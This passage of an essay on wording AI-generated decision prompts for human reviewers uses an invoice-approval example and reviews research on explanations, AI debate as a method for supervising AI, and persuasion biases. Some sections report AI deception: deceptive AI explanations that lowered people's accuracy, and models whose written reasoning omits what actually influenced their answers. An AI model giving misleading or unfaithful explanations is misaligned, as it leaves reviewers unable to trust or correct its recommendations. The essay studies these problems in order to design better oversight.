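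If lists generally had this effect, putting a reason beside every option would be a bad idea. The list was meant to remind doctors of alternatives, but most took the first entry even when it was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named diagnoses may look like a complete set, much as the shortened fault trees did, and so discourage doctors from thinking of others.

However, the AI's first answer was right on 80% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and on 65% with the list. That gap of 15 percentage points is larger than the 9.7-point gap between the two groups of radiologists, so a good part of the advantage may come from better advice instead of a better format.

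The list included the right diagnosis in 16 of the 20 cases, as often as the step-by-step answer was right. In three of those cases the right diagnosis was second on the list, so the radiologists had to pass over the first entry to reach it. The comparison is fair for deciding which format to use with GPT-4, but it doesn't show how well doctors would use the two formats if the AI's first answer were equally good in both.

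Spitzer and colleagues checked this in two ways, and the results conflict. In a statistical model that adjusted for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were correct, radiologists still did best with step-by-step reasoning. But step-by-step reasoning no longer beat five diagnoses when the researchers looked only at cases in which the AI was right in all three formats or wrong in all three. In those cases, the radiologists were right in 95.8% of assessments with five diagnoses, 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 89.6% with a single diagnosis and 77.6% without help.

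Judging by the percentages, the matched comparison covered only eight cases, and accuracy was so high that the AI must have been right on nearly all of them. The comparison suggests that the list did no harm when the AI was right, but it provides little evidence about what happens when the AI is wrong.

The figures on following wrong diagnoses are also less reliable than the number of assessments makes them seem. They come from seven cases for the list, five for the single diagnosis and four for step-by-step reasoning, and the cases were not all the same. One especially tempting wrong diagnosis could change a percentage a lot, because every radiologist in the group saw it. The gap between 30% and 80% is large enough to take seriously, but the comparison needs to be repeated with the same wrong diagnoses in every format.

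### What the radiologists' list said about the alternatives

It is also unclear how far the study tested giving a reason for every option. Spitzer and colleagues describe the list in their methods as five diagnoses with a short justification each, but in their discussion they write that it gave no explicit reasoning for each one. The example they print, from a woman with melanoma of the eye, does justify every diagnosis.

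The list put "metastatic carcinoma" first, as the best fit. It then gave four other diagnoses, none of them melanoma, mostly with reasons why each was less likely. Lymphoma, for instance, was possible because of the mass but would not usually spread so widely. A doctor reading this gets one argument for the leading answer and four against the alternatives, which is the one-sided pattern Miller objected to. The step-by-step version focused on the patient's history and reached the right diagnosis.

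The list differed from the step-by-step answer in four ways: the number of diagnoses, their ranking, the direction of the arguments, and the space for each. The list averaged about 42 words per diagnosis (209 words for five), while the step-by-step answer spent 189 on one. Any of these differences could explain the poor result. A list of two options with a real argument for each would avoid most of the problems in the example, but this experiment doesn't show that it would work.

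### One reason, a reason for each, or none

The experiments suggest that designers should not expect reasons to make reviewers careful. The most natural decision prompt keeps the recommendation and adds arguments about the alternatives, but this has not worked well. It made no significant difference to accuracy for the people Bansal and colleagues tested, or for those in Kornowicz's experiment who saw both a recommendation and evidence. The radiologists' list took a similar form, marking its first answer as the best fit.

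Leaving out every reason is therefore a serious option. It gives reviewers less to read, and in these two experiments a recommendation without explanations did at least as well as one with them. For an invoice, the prompt could show the two amounts and the relevant dates, then list the actions without reasons, since a clerk who can compare the dates may not need any.

Giving a reason only for the recommended option is harder to defend. The results on beer reviews and law questions suggest that the reason makes that option more persuasive when the recommendation is wrong. A clerk may also assume that the options without reasons have nothing in their favor. If the company has time to write and check only one reason, it would do better to write none.

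There is still a good argument for putting a reason beside every option, because a reason can give reviewers a fact they would otherwise have to look up, and none of these experiments measured how much that helps. Participants already had the facts of each case in front of them (the features of the house, the details about the person, the whole review or the scans), and the AI's reasons mostly pointed to things they could see. The clerk has to open a file to find the order date, so a reason that mentions the date makes the check easier.

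The extra reading time is a small objection by comparison. At 10 to 16 seconds per prompt, a clerk who answers 100 prompts a month would spend 17 to 27 more minutes on them, which comes to €11 to €18 if the clerk's time costs €40 an hour. If an average missed error costs €500, the reasons would pay for themselves by preventing one error every two years. But they might prevent none, and they might lead the clerk to reject some valid invoices, so the company has to count both the errors prevented and the valid invoices rejected before assuming that the time is well spent.

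Requiring a reason for every option can also produce empty explanations. Google's question tool requires an explanation beside each option, and a system with no reason to give will restate the label. A better rule is that the system should give a reason drawn from the case for each action it proposes, and a developer should look into any action for which it can't. The action may be padding that should be removed, or the system may have failed to retrieve a document that contains the reason. The exit is an exception. It needs only a line explaining when to use it, because it covers what the system has no information about.

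### The invoice prompt with a reason for each payment

On the invoice prompt, both payments have something in their favour, so the partial payment can have a reason of its own:

> **Over order**
> Invoice 2291 exceeds the purchase order. How should we proceed?
>
> 1. **Pay in full (Recommended)**: The supplier is reliable, and the amount matches its current price list.
> 2. **Pay undisputed part**: The buyer placed the order before the supplier raised its price.
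> 3. **Something else is wrong**: For example, the goods may be damaged or the order may have changed. Describe the problem in one line. We will hold payment while the buyer checks.

A clerk who reads both payment lines can now see that there are two prices and that the order date decides which applies. The earlier versions didn't show this. But the clerk has to trust the new line, because the prompt still shows neither date. If the system had misread an order of 5 June as one of 5 May, the clerk would see the same sentence.

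## Letting the AI argue for each option

Each payment line on the invoice prompt now states a fact. An AI system could go further and plead for each payment, as two opposing lawyers would, and leave the clerk to decide between them:

> 1. **Pay in full**: All 200 valves arrived, and €46 is the supplier's current list price. Underpaying a reliable supplier over a routine price change puts the next delivery at risk.
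> 2. **Pay undisputed part**: The buyer agreed to pay €40 a valve. A supplier can't raise the price of an order it has already accepted, and paying €9,200 would give away €1,200.

Both lines sound reasonable, but only the second is right. Each is an argument for its option rather than a description of it, because it leaves out whatever would support the other option.

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this kind of debate to help people supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two systems argue for opposing answers, and a human judge picks one. They hoped that a false answer would be harder to defend than a true one, because the opponent can attack its weakest claim. *When does debate help a weak judge?* explains that the attack also gives the judge a smaller problem to check. If one side claims that the new price applies to the invoice, the other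 can reply that the order is dated 20 May, and the clerk only has to look up that date.

The worry is that a fluent AI model can make any answer sound right. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports an experiment in which people rated how much they believed true and false news headlines. Their accuracy was 14 percentage points lower after they read deceptive AI explanations than with no feedback, because they believed the false headlines more and the true ones less. The comparison didn't include opposing arguments, so it doesn't show whether one would have undone the damage.

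### Readers who could look at the story

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested the simplest version, with one argument for each of two answers. They hired 14 writers to argue for right and wrong answers to questions about long passages, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Each argument was limited to 500 characters and came with one to three excerpts from the passage. The writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and the bonus was five times as large for a wrong answer.

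The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds to look at the story before choosing. On some questions they had only the story, on others they also had the excerpts for both answers, and on the rest they had the story, the excerpts and the arguments. About half of the questions had a wrong answer that had tempted both hurried and careful readers. On these, the excerpts raised the judges' accuracy from 68.0% to 73.3%, but adding the arguments did not raise it further (71.7%).

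One possible reason is that the two arguments did not respond to each other. A follow-up study, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added a rebuttal to each argument. It also used the 16 best judges from a pilot and gave them up to five minutes per judgement. These judges were right 74.8% of the time with excerpts alone and 72.2% with arguments and rebuttals, but the difference was not significant.

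The judges could also decline to answer, much as a clerk can use the exit on the invoice prompt. When the researchers made declining more rewarding, wrong answers among judges who read the arguments and rebuttals fell from 20.7% to 13.3%. Right answers also fell, from 72.2% to 64.7%, so the judges lost about one right answer for each wrong one they avoided. At that rate, encouraging clerks to use an exit is worthwhile only if an error is more than twice as bad as passing the case to someone else.

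Si and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, compared explanations with web search by asking 80 online workers to check factual claims. Workers who read a language model's explanation were about as accurate as those who used a search engine, and more efficient, but they relied on the explanation too much when it was wrong. Explaining both why the claim might be true and why it might be false reduced this overreliance, but workers who saw both explanations were still not significantly more accurate than those who used the search engine. Giving people search results and explanations together was no better than giving them search results alone.

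### Judges who had only quotations

Debate did better when the judges could not read the source. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked judges difficult questions about short science fiction stories that only the debaters could read. The debaters, mostly students from New York University's debate team, could show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge questioned a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

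Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, in which a single adviser argued for one answer (p = 0.04). The debates were also about a third shorter. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advisers, there was no real difference in accuracy, with 78% for debate and 80% for consultancy. GPT-4 was less persuasive than human advisers when arguing alone for a wrong answer. Judges were still right 87% of the time with GPT-4, compared with 60% with a human.

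*NYU code debates update postmortem* describes a later project at the same university that had a similar problem. Five people who could not program tried to judge what short programs would output, while AI models argued for each answer. One model defended a wrong answer by claiming that 14 is less than 5. The researchers dropped the project after two pilots because testing whether debate exposes convincing lies requires a model that can lie convincingly. They did not count the outcome as evidence against debate.

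Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got stronger arguments by having the model write 16 versions of each one and keeping the most persuasive. They again hid the story from the judges and verified the quotations automatically. Human judges were right 88% of the time with a debate, 78% with one adviser and 60% with no help. In tests with AI judges, greater persuasiveness made judgements more accurate when two equally skilled debaters argued opposite sides, but less accurate when there was only one adviser.

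### Contested claims and persuasive tricks

In both of those experiments, the judges had little reason to favour either answer before the debate began. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19, on which people already had opinions. Among judges who accepted the scientific consensus, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1% after an AI debate and fell from 63.4% to 55.9% after a session with one AI adviser. People sceptical of the consensus benefited less from debate, by 4.7 points.

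*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. About half of them started with a false belief about the topic, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides over three rounds, with no hidden source text to quote from. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it (p = 0.028). With one adviser instead of a debate, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be chance.

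Some of the gain may be a return to chance, because the people who saw a debate started below the 50% that guessing between two answers would give. Judging by the percentages, each group had only 80 to 90 people, so chance could also explain the nine-point gap between their final scores. Even after the debate, more than four in ten judgements were wrong.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested how easily style can sway a judge. They generated 68 debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most of them, one side used a persuasive technique that added few or no new facts about the case. Each of 369 people read one debate and named the culprit. The techniques moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right.

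Ordinary persuasive writing may have a smaller effect, because the researchers kept only debates in which the technique had already swayed at least one AI judge. But the technique worked even though participants also saw an opposing argument. Participants who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. They may have been more careful readers, so telling everyone to look at the evidence might not help.

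### Why some debates helped

| Experiment | What judges could see of the source | Rounds | Accuracy in the comparison | Accuracy with both sides argued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, arguments only | The story, for 90 seconds | 1 | 73.3% (excerpts alone) | 71.7% |
| Parrish and colleagues, with rebuttals | The story, for up to five minutes | 2 | 74.8% (excerpts alone) | 72.2% |
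| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Quotations | 2.7 on average | 74% (one adviser) | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | Quotations | 3 | 60% (no help) | 88% |
| Carro and colleagues | Nothing | 3 | 41.3% (before the debate) | 57.6% |

The successful debates had more rounds, but the extra rounds probably did not cause the success. Adding rebuttals made no difference in the experiment by Parrish and colleagues. The AI judges that Khan and colleagues tested did best after one or two rounds. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen et al., 2024) found AI judges equally accurate after one round and two. The main evidence for more rounds is that in 25% of the wrong verdicts Michael and colleagues examined, the judge had stopped the debate after a single round. That figure means little unless we know what share of the correct verdicts also came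 after one round.

The material that judges could compare the arguments with seems to matter more. Parrish and colleagues compared arguments plus excerpts with the excerpts alone, so their result measures the effect of adding arguments. Khan and colleagues compared a debate full of quotations with no help, so their 28-point gain combines the effects of the arguments and the quotations. When they separated the two for AI judges, quotations without arguments gave the best results and arguments without verified quotations gave the worst. Evidence from the source helped, while the arguments added nothing or did harm, so the two experiments agree more than their titles suggest.

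Quotations alone don't fully explain the benefit of debate, however. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, single advisers quoted more of the story per round than debaters did, but judges did worse with them. In 52% of the wrong verdicts with a single adviser, the adviser was hiding the key evidence and the judge failed to get it out of them. In a debate, the opponent has a strong reason to present that evidence. The benefit probably comes from letting each side choose what the judge sees. Parrish and colleagues' excerpts had this advantage even without the arguments, because writers on both sides had picked them.

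The debates about COVID-19 and little-known technology also suggest that arguments can help people who know little about a subject and can't look anything up. But in reviewing earlier work, Carro and colleagues report that debate does not consistently beat letting judges answer directly unless the debaters have information the judges lack.

### How often the single adviser is right

As in the house-price experiment, the AI's advice in the comparison with one adviser was wrong half the time, which favours debate. The figures from Michael and colleagues give a rough idea of what happens with a better adviser. Judges resisted a wrong adviser 60% of the time, so their overall accuracy of 74% implies that they were right about 88% of the time when the adviser was right. If the adviser is right in a share q of cases and the judges behave as before:

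> accuracy with one adviser = 0.88 × q + 0.60 × (1 − q)

This reaches the 84% that judges achieved with debate when q is about 86%. If the system is right on 98% of invoices, the formula gives 87%, while a clerk who followed every recommendation would be right 98% of the time. Replacing the recommendation with two equally forceful arguments would hide the system's most useful information, that one of them is probably wrong. Debate makes more sense for the few cases where the system has low confidence.

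One of the two answers was also always right in these experiments, but no one can guarantee that a set of options will include the right action. When it doesn't, every argument is for a wrong one. For example, if 30 valves are cracked, a debate over whether to pay €9,200 or €8,000 will not reveal it, because neither side gains by mentioning the damage.

### What fits in one sentence

A prompt with one sentence beside each option most resembles the single-round design that failed. Parrish and colleagues allowed 500 characters and up to three excerpts per answer, while a per-option reason may have only 15 words, with no excerpt and no rebuttal. There is no good reason to expect that making such a short reason more persuasive will make the clerk more accurate.

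The excerpts are easier to carry over. A clerk who has not opened the file is much like a judge who cannot read the story, and a short quotation from a document could supply the missing fact. The company's software should copy the quotation directly from the document so that the AI system can't misquote it. Khan and colleagues limit their findings to debates with this kind of verified evidence, because without it the side arguing for the wrong answer could invent a story in which that answer is right.

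A genuine quotation can still mislead. The supplier's price list does show €46, but a prompt that quoted only that line would support the wrong payment. The clerk also needs to see the line from the purchase order that supports the other payment. So if the system quotes a document for one option, it should search equally thoroughly for one that supports the other.

The system may not do this unprompted. In the experiments, each answer had someone trying to make it win, and Parrish and colleagues paid extra for winning with the harder one. When a single model recommends full payment and then writes a line for each option, nothing pushes it to find the best case for the alternative. A developer could use a separate run of the model to write the case for each option, without including the system's recommendation in the prompt.

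The two sides can also argue before the clerk sees anything. Arnesen and colleagues trained some models to win debates and others to persuade a judge without an opponent. They then showed AI judges one argument for each answer, with no rebuttals, and the judges were more accurate when the arguments came from the models trained to debate. The clerk may therefore benefit from the exchange without seeing it, though the study didn't test this with human judges.

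### When neither option is false

A manager might reply that this matters little, because most decisions at work aren't between a true claim and a false one. Suppose the supplier offers a 2% discount on the €8,000 if the company pays 20 days early. Paying early saves €160, and waiting keeps €8,000 in the bank for longer. Both statements are true, so the clerk has no lie to detect, and accuracy, which all the debate experiments measured, doesn't apply.

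The reply is right about the experiments, and Michael and colleagues make a similar point. They write that when a question has no settled answer, the best answer depends on the judge's situation, values and goals. The debaters then need to know these or ask about them, and they risk talking the judge into a framing of the question that leads to the wrong choice for that judge.

But having the AI argue for each option is poorly suited to a choice between trade-offs. The side defending a true answer can at least draw on the facts, but when both options are defensible, nothing in the format favours the one that suits the company, and the better-written argument may decide the matter. If clerks would otherwise split evenly, a shift like the one Liu and colleagues measured would raise the number choosing one option from 50 out of 100 to about 59, for no reason connected with the company's interests.

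Plain figures would help the clerk more. At 8% annual interest, keeping €8,000 for 20 more days is worth about €35, so the company should take the €160 unless it is short of cash. The finance department knows whether it is, but the AI system may not have that information. The figures can contain errors even when neither option is wrong, so the clerk still has something to check.

The order date settles which price applies to invoice 2291, so there is no trade-off to weigh. But there seems to be one because the argument for paying in full includes the next delivery. A clerk who accepts that framing may decide that €1,200 is worth paying to keep a good supplier happy, without checking whether the company owes the money.

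## Writing the reason beside each option

The clerk had to weigh two arguments about invoice 2291 without being given anything to look up. A better reason would point the clerk to the order date. Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. For an explanation to help in this way, checking the answer has to take less effort than working it out alone.

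### Reasons that a reviewer can check

In Fok and Weld's main example, an AI system reports that a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, a person must either solve the maze or trust the system. If the system draws a route, the person can follow it and quickly see whether it crosses a wall. A route that crosses a wall is a bad explanation, but the maze may still have another way out. Similarly, a reviewer who finds a false reason beside an option has not shown that the option is wrong.

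The same kind of explanation can make the answer to one question easy to verify but be no help with another. A highlighted sentence from a trusted source is enough to confirm where Albert Einstein was born. A few highlighted phrases of praise aren't enough to confirm that a film review is positive, because the critic may have ended by calling the film terrible. The reason on the invoice prompt, "the amount matches its current price list", has the same problem, because the clerk can confirm it and still not know which price applies to this order.

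Fok and Weld listed 29 results from earlier studies. In the five where the explanation made the answer easier to verify, people with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three people did so even without the explanation, when they saw just the AI's answer and its confidence. This pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because Fok and Weld decided which explanations were verifiable when the results were already known. The five results also came from tasks well suited to checking, such as mazes and trivia questions.

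The benefit of a good check can be large. Suppose the AI is right in a share a of cases, and a reviewer working alone is right in a share h. If the reviewer can always tell whether the AI is right, and solves the remaining cases alone, then:

> accuracy = a + (1 − a) × h

If the AI is right 90% of the time and the clerk 80%, the formula gives 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.80, or 98%. It assumes that the cases the AI gets wrong are no harder for the clerk than other cases.

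Suppose the maze has three exits and someone has to find the one with the shortest route. A line drawn to the recommended exit shows that a person can reach it, but not that the other two are further away. Fok and Weld predict, but did not test, that showing one route would not help people here, while showing the shortest route to each exit would. If they are right, the reasons beside the options should all address the same comparison, because a reason that mentions only its own option can't show that the option is better than another.

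### Saying how the options differ

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, tested explanations that compare two options. Participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people such as Natalie, who is 62, not very active, and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. With a one-sided explanation, the AI recommended Pilates and listed everything in its favour. With a contrastive explanation, participants read that many people would choose resistance training, which may build more muscle, but that Pilates does more for flexibility.

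A model trained on other people's unaided answers predicted the likely alternative. Another group saw a comparison with a randomly chosen exercise, and another chose first and then saw a comparison with their own choice. Everyone answered five questions alone, then 14 with their group's form of help, then five more alone. The AI was right on ten of the 14. The analysis covered 628 participants and adjusted for how well each had done at the start.

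| Help on the 14 questions | Right answers during those questions | Wrong AI suggestions followed | Right answers afterwards, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | (no AI) | 32% |
| Reasons for the AI's choice only | 58% | 58% | 39% |
| Comparison with a likely choice | 56% | 58% | 47% |
| Comparison with a random choice | 54% | 54% | 41% |
| Comparison with the person's own choice | 57% | 59% | 43% |

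While people had the AI's help, neither their accuracy nor their overreliance differed significantly between one-sided and contrastive explanations. But when they later worked on their own, people who had seen comparisons with a likely choice got 47% right, compared with 39% for people who had seen one-sided explanations (p = 0.02). That matters to a company whose clerks are losing practice at matching invoices, though the experiment measured learning only within a single session.

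An important limitation of the result on overreliance is that whenever the AI was wrong, the exercise it predicted as the likely alternative was even worse. On those four questions, participants read why one wrong answer was better than another. The invoice prompt is different, because the partial payment is right when the recommendation to pay in full is wrong. Buçinca and colleagues leave open whether a comparison with a better alternative would reduce overreliance.

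*Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026) examines how individual pieces of AI information affect experts' thinking. The researchers observed six intensive care teams, then asked 25 physicians to think aloud while planning treatment for four patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. For three of the patients, the physicians could see some of eight kinds of information, or "cues", such as a risk score, a recommended plan, or what other doctors had done for similar patients.

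An option's label can bring a course of action to mind before the reviewer has read any reason for it. For one patient, 12 of the 19 physicians who saw a screen mentioning diuretics, which remove excess fluid, considered giving them, compared with one of the six physicians without AI.

The physicians also focused more on what was unusual about a patient than on what was typical. One screen flagged a history of heart valve disease in a patient whose latest scan showed none, and four of the five physicians who saw it looked for other signs of how the heart was working. The researchers saw no influence from the cue listing features the patient shared with similar cases. On the invoice prompt, the space is better used to say that the order was placed before the price rise, which is unusual, than that the invoice matches the current price list, which is typical.

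Some cues persuaded physicians even though they weren't about the patient. In four instances, physicians dropped a plan after seeing that very few doctors had chosen it. A line such as "Clerks usually pay this supplier in full" might sway a clerk in the same way, although it has no bearing on the order date. The numbers in this study are very small, and sepsis treatment often has no clear right answer, so it shows which information changed the physicians' thinking but not whether their decisions improved.

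### Reasons with nothing in them

In the first version of the invoice prompt, the text beside "Hold payment" was "Puts the payment on hold." One experiment suggests that such a line can work almost as well as a real reason. For *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) approached 120 people who were about to use a library's copying machine and asked to go first. Some people heard only the request, while others also heard an empty reason, "because I have to make copies", or a real one, "because I'm in a rush". The researchers counted the favour as small if the person asking had fewer pages to copy than the person at the machine.

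| People who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 9 of 15 (60%) | 14 of 15 (93%) | 15 of 16 (94%) |
| Large favour | 6 of 25 (24%) | 6 of 25 (24%) | 10 of 24 (42%) |

Langer and her colleagues concluded that people asked for a small favour respond to the form of a reason without attending to its content, and that they start to think when the favour inconveniences them. If so, empty reasons are risky in decision prompts. Approving a payment takes the clerk one click, whether it is for €30 or €9,200, so even approving a large payment may feel like a small favour.

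But the experiment only weakly supports such a broad claim. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), points out that across small and large favours combined, 37.5% of people agreed without a reason, 50% with an empty one and 62.5% with a real one. The 12.5-point gap between the first two has a standard error of 11 points. The contrast between small and large favours, on which the theory depends, is 33 points with a standard error of 19.

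Later studies have not strengthened the case. Folkes (1985, *Mindlessness or mindfulness*) ran three more studies at copying machines and did not reproduce the result. In the first, people agreed less often when the reason was "because I don't want to wait" than when it was "because I feel really sick", so they were evidently listening. Folkes used different wording from the original, and Langer and her colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not. Heino, Knittle and colleagues (2018, *Simple and rationale-providing SMS reminders to promote accelerometer use*) tested the idea on 280 young people who had agreed to receive daily texts about wearing a motion sensor. Some texts gave a reason, such as "Because your participation is precious". According to a summary by Irrational Labs, the reasons made no reliable difference to how long people wore the sensor.

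Experiments with AI systems have produced conflicting results about the direction of the effect. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) gave 30 people a prototype that recommended food with no explanation, an empty explanation or a real one. People trusted the prototype about as much with empty explanations as with real ones. But each group had only about ten people, so Eiband and colleagues could easily have missed a difference, and trusting a system is not the same as following its advice.

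In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether songs had won or lost in the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave plausible but bogus explanations than when it gave none. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) similarly found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. An empty reason gives reviewers nothing to check and may lead them to trust a system more or less than it deserves.

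### Length, confidence and reasons people can repeat

A reason with real content can still mislead reviewers if it is longer than the reasons beside the other options. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Smyth and colleagues showed people a language model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions, with explanations. People generally overestimated the accuracy of the answers, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

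The researchers then reworded the explanations to reflect the model's confidence. This brought people's confidence closer to the model's and helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. The prompt should therefore indicate when an AI system has low confidence that it read a scanned order date correctly.

Things other than length also make people too confident. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* describes a fact-checking experiment in which average confidence in wrong judgements was above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. It was higher among people who had search results than among those who had only the model's explanations. Quotations beside the options could also make a clerk too confident.

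*Reason-Based Choice*, a 1993 article by Eldar Shafir, Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky, argues that people may also prefer an option because they can easily justify it. In one example, students imagined that they could buy a cheap holiday just after a difficult exam. Of those told they had passed, 54% would buy it, as would 57% of those told they had failed. Of those who did not yet know the result, only 32% would buy it, and most of the others would pay a fee to postpone the decision. Students could justify the holiday as a celebration if they had passed or as a chance to recover if they had failed, but those who didn't know their result had neither reason to give.

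Another of their examples has replicated less well. People deciding which of two parents should get custody tended to pick the parent with more striking good and bad points, whether they were asked whom to award custody or whom to deny it. In 2018, Many Labs 2, a much larger replication across many laboratories, found a small effect in the opposite direction. The option with the most vivid reason may therefore not always be chosen.

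A clerk who expects a manager to ask about a payment can easily use a reason like "The supplier is reliable" to defend it. That sounds responsible, but it is equally true whichever price applies. Each option should instead come with a reason that would justify choosing it only if it were the right choice.

### When the stated reason isn't the real one

Suppose the AI system recommends paying in full because the company has nearly always paid this supplier in full. When asked for a reason, it writes that the amount matches the current price list. The clerk opens the price list, finds €46 and approves the payment. The clerk has made a real check, but the price list had no part in the recommendation.

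Language models do leave out things that influenced their answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint led a model to change its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Both models are now old, so the percentages may not apply to current ones. But these models had room to reason at length, and a 15-word reason has much less space for everything that mattered.

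Fok and Weld argue that an unfaithful reason matters less than it seems for a single decision. A reason that lets the reviewer verify the answer is useful even if the AI reached the answer in another way. The order date settles which price applies, however the system arrived at its recommendation. An unfaithful reason does more harm when the reviewer can't check it, because the reviewer is relying on the system's account of itself. It also does harm over time, because a clerk who reads false accounts of how the system works will misjudge when to trust it.

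A prompt should present its reasons as facts about the options and avoid headings such as "Why the AI recommends this". Such a heading is a claim about the system's reasoning, which the clerk can't confirm and the developer usually can't either.

### A procedure for writing the lines

These findings suggest a way to write the text beside each option. A developer can give the steps to the AI system as instructions and have the company's software supply the facts:

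1. Find the fact that decides between the options. On the invoice, it is the order date.
2. Beside each option, write the main consequence of choosing it, with the amount or date.
3. Add the fact that would make the option wrong.
4. Link to the document where the reviewer can look that fact up. If several options depend on the same fact, give it once, above the list.
5. Read the lines together. Remove anything that would be just as true beside another option, take out words of praise, and shorten the longest line instead of padding the shortest.

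For some choices, such as whether to pay early for a discount, no fact makes an option wrong. The line can then give the condition that would make the option worse, for example "Worse if the company needs the cash this month."

The advice to make reasons checkable has the most experimental support, from the maze experiments and the pattern in Fok and Weld's list. The exercise experiment gives some support for basing the reasons on a shared comparison, but only for improving learning, not decisions. The advice to keep the lines equally long is an inference from Steyvers and colleagues, who varied the length of explanations for single answers and did not study lists.

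The advice to ask for the fact that would overturn an option is also an inference. It is based on the trainee anaesthetists who did best by looking for evidence against their first idea, and on the physicians who investigated what was odd about a patient. The advice to state the consequence is based on common sense, because a clerk should know what a button does before pressing it. None of these studies tested the steps together.

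### The invoice prompt, rewritten

| Part of the prompt | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Invoice 2291 exceeds the purchase order. How should we proceed? | Invoice 2291 is €1,200 over the purchase order. It uses a price for orders placed from 1 June. Order date: 20 May (open purchase order). How should we proceed? |
| Pay in full (Recommended) | The supplier is reliable, and the amount matches its current price list. | Pays €9,200 and closes the invoice. Wrong if the buyer ordered before 1 June. |
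| Pay undisputed part | The buyer placed the order before the supplier raised its price. | Pays €8,000 and queries €1,200. Wrong if the buyer ordered on 1 June or later. |
| Something else is wrong | For example, the goods may be damaged or the order may have changed. Describe the problem in one line. We will hold payment while the buyer checks. | No change |

Step 5 removes the mention of the supplier's reliability. The price list is now in the question, where it explains the excess without supporting any option. The company's software copies the order date from the purchase order, and the clerk can open the order if the date looks odd.

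The two payment lines are 14 and 15 words long. If the buyer had ordered on 5 June, the lines would stay the same, but the date above them and the right answer would change. A developer can test for neutral wording in this way. If the lines would have to change when the deciding fact changes, they are probably slanted toward one answer.

When the records contain both dates, the company probably doesn't need a clerk, because a simple rule could compare the dates and choose the price. The clerk could then focus on invoices where the order has no date, or where the buyer and the supplier agreed on a different price by email. Trying to write down the fact that would overturn each option is a good way to find the questions a rule could settle.

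A clerk who does get this prompt can compare the dates in a few seconds. But "Pay in full" still comes first and is still labeled "Recommended", so a clerk who skims may click it without reading either date.

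## Ordering the options, marking a recommendation and delaying it

A designer can change the order of the options, whether one is marked as recommended, and when the reviewer sees the system's recommendation, all without rewording the prompt.

### Why the first option gains

In 1991 the psychologist Jon Krosnick proposed an explanation for why the order of options affects survey answers. A careful respondent works out what the question means, searches memory, weighs what comes to mind and picks the answer that fits best. Many respondents instead stop at the first answer that seems acceptable, which Krosnick called satisficing, a term he took from the economist Herbert Simon. When the options are listed on a page or screen, satisficing favours those near the top. Krosnick expected more of it when a question is hard and when people have little ability or motivation to answer it well.

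Researchers can measure the effect of order in Ohio elections, because officials rotate the order of candidates' names between precincts. Joanne Miller and Krosnick (1998) analysed 118 races from 1992. Name order made a difference in 48% of them, and candidates won on average 2.5 percentage points more of the vote when their names came first than when they came last. The advantage was larger when the ballot didn't show the candidates' parties. Voters seem to rely on position most when they have little other information, which is another reason to put the dates on the invoice prompt.

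People don't always favour the first option. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answering multiple-choice questions with randomly ordered options picked the first one in 20.9% of 1,618 answers, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Position probably affects choices more in long lists than in short ones. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) found that people choosing from 48 song titles favoured some positions more strongly than AI agents did, but a clerk can see three options at a glance.

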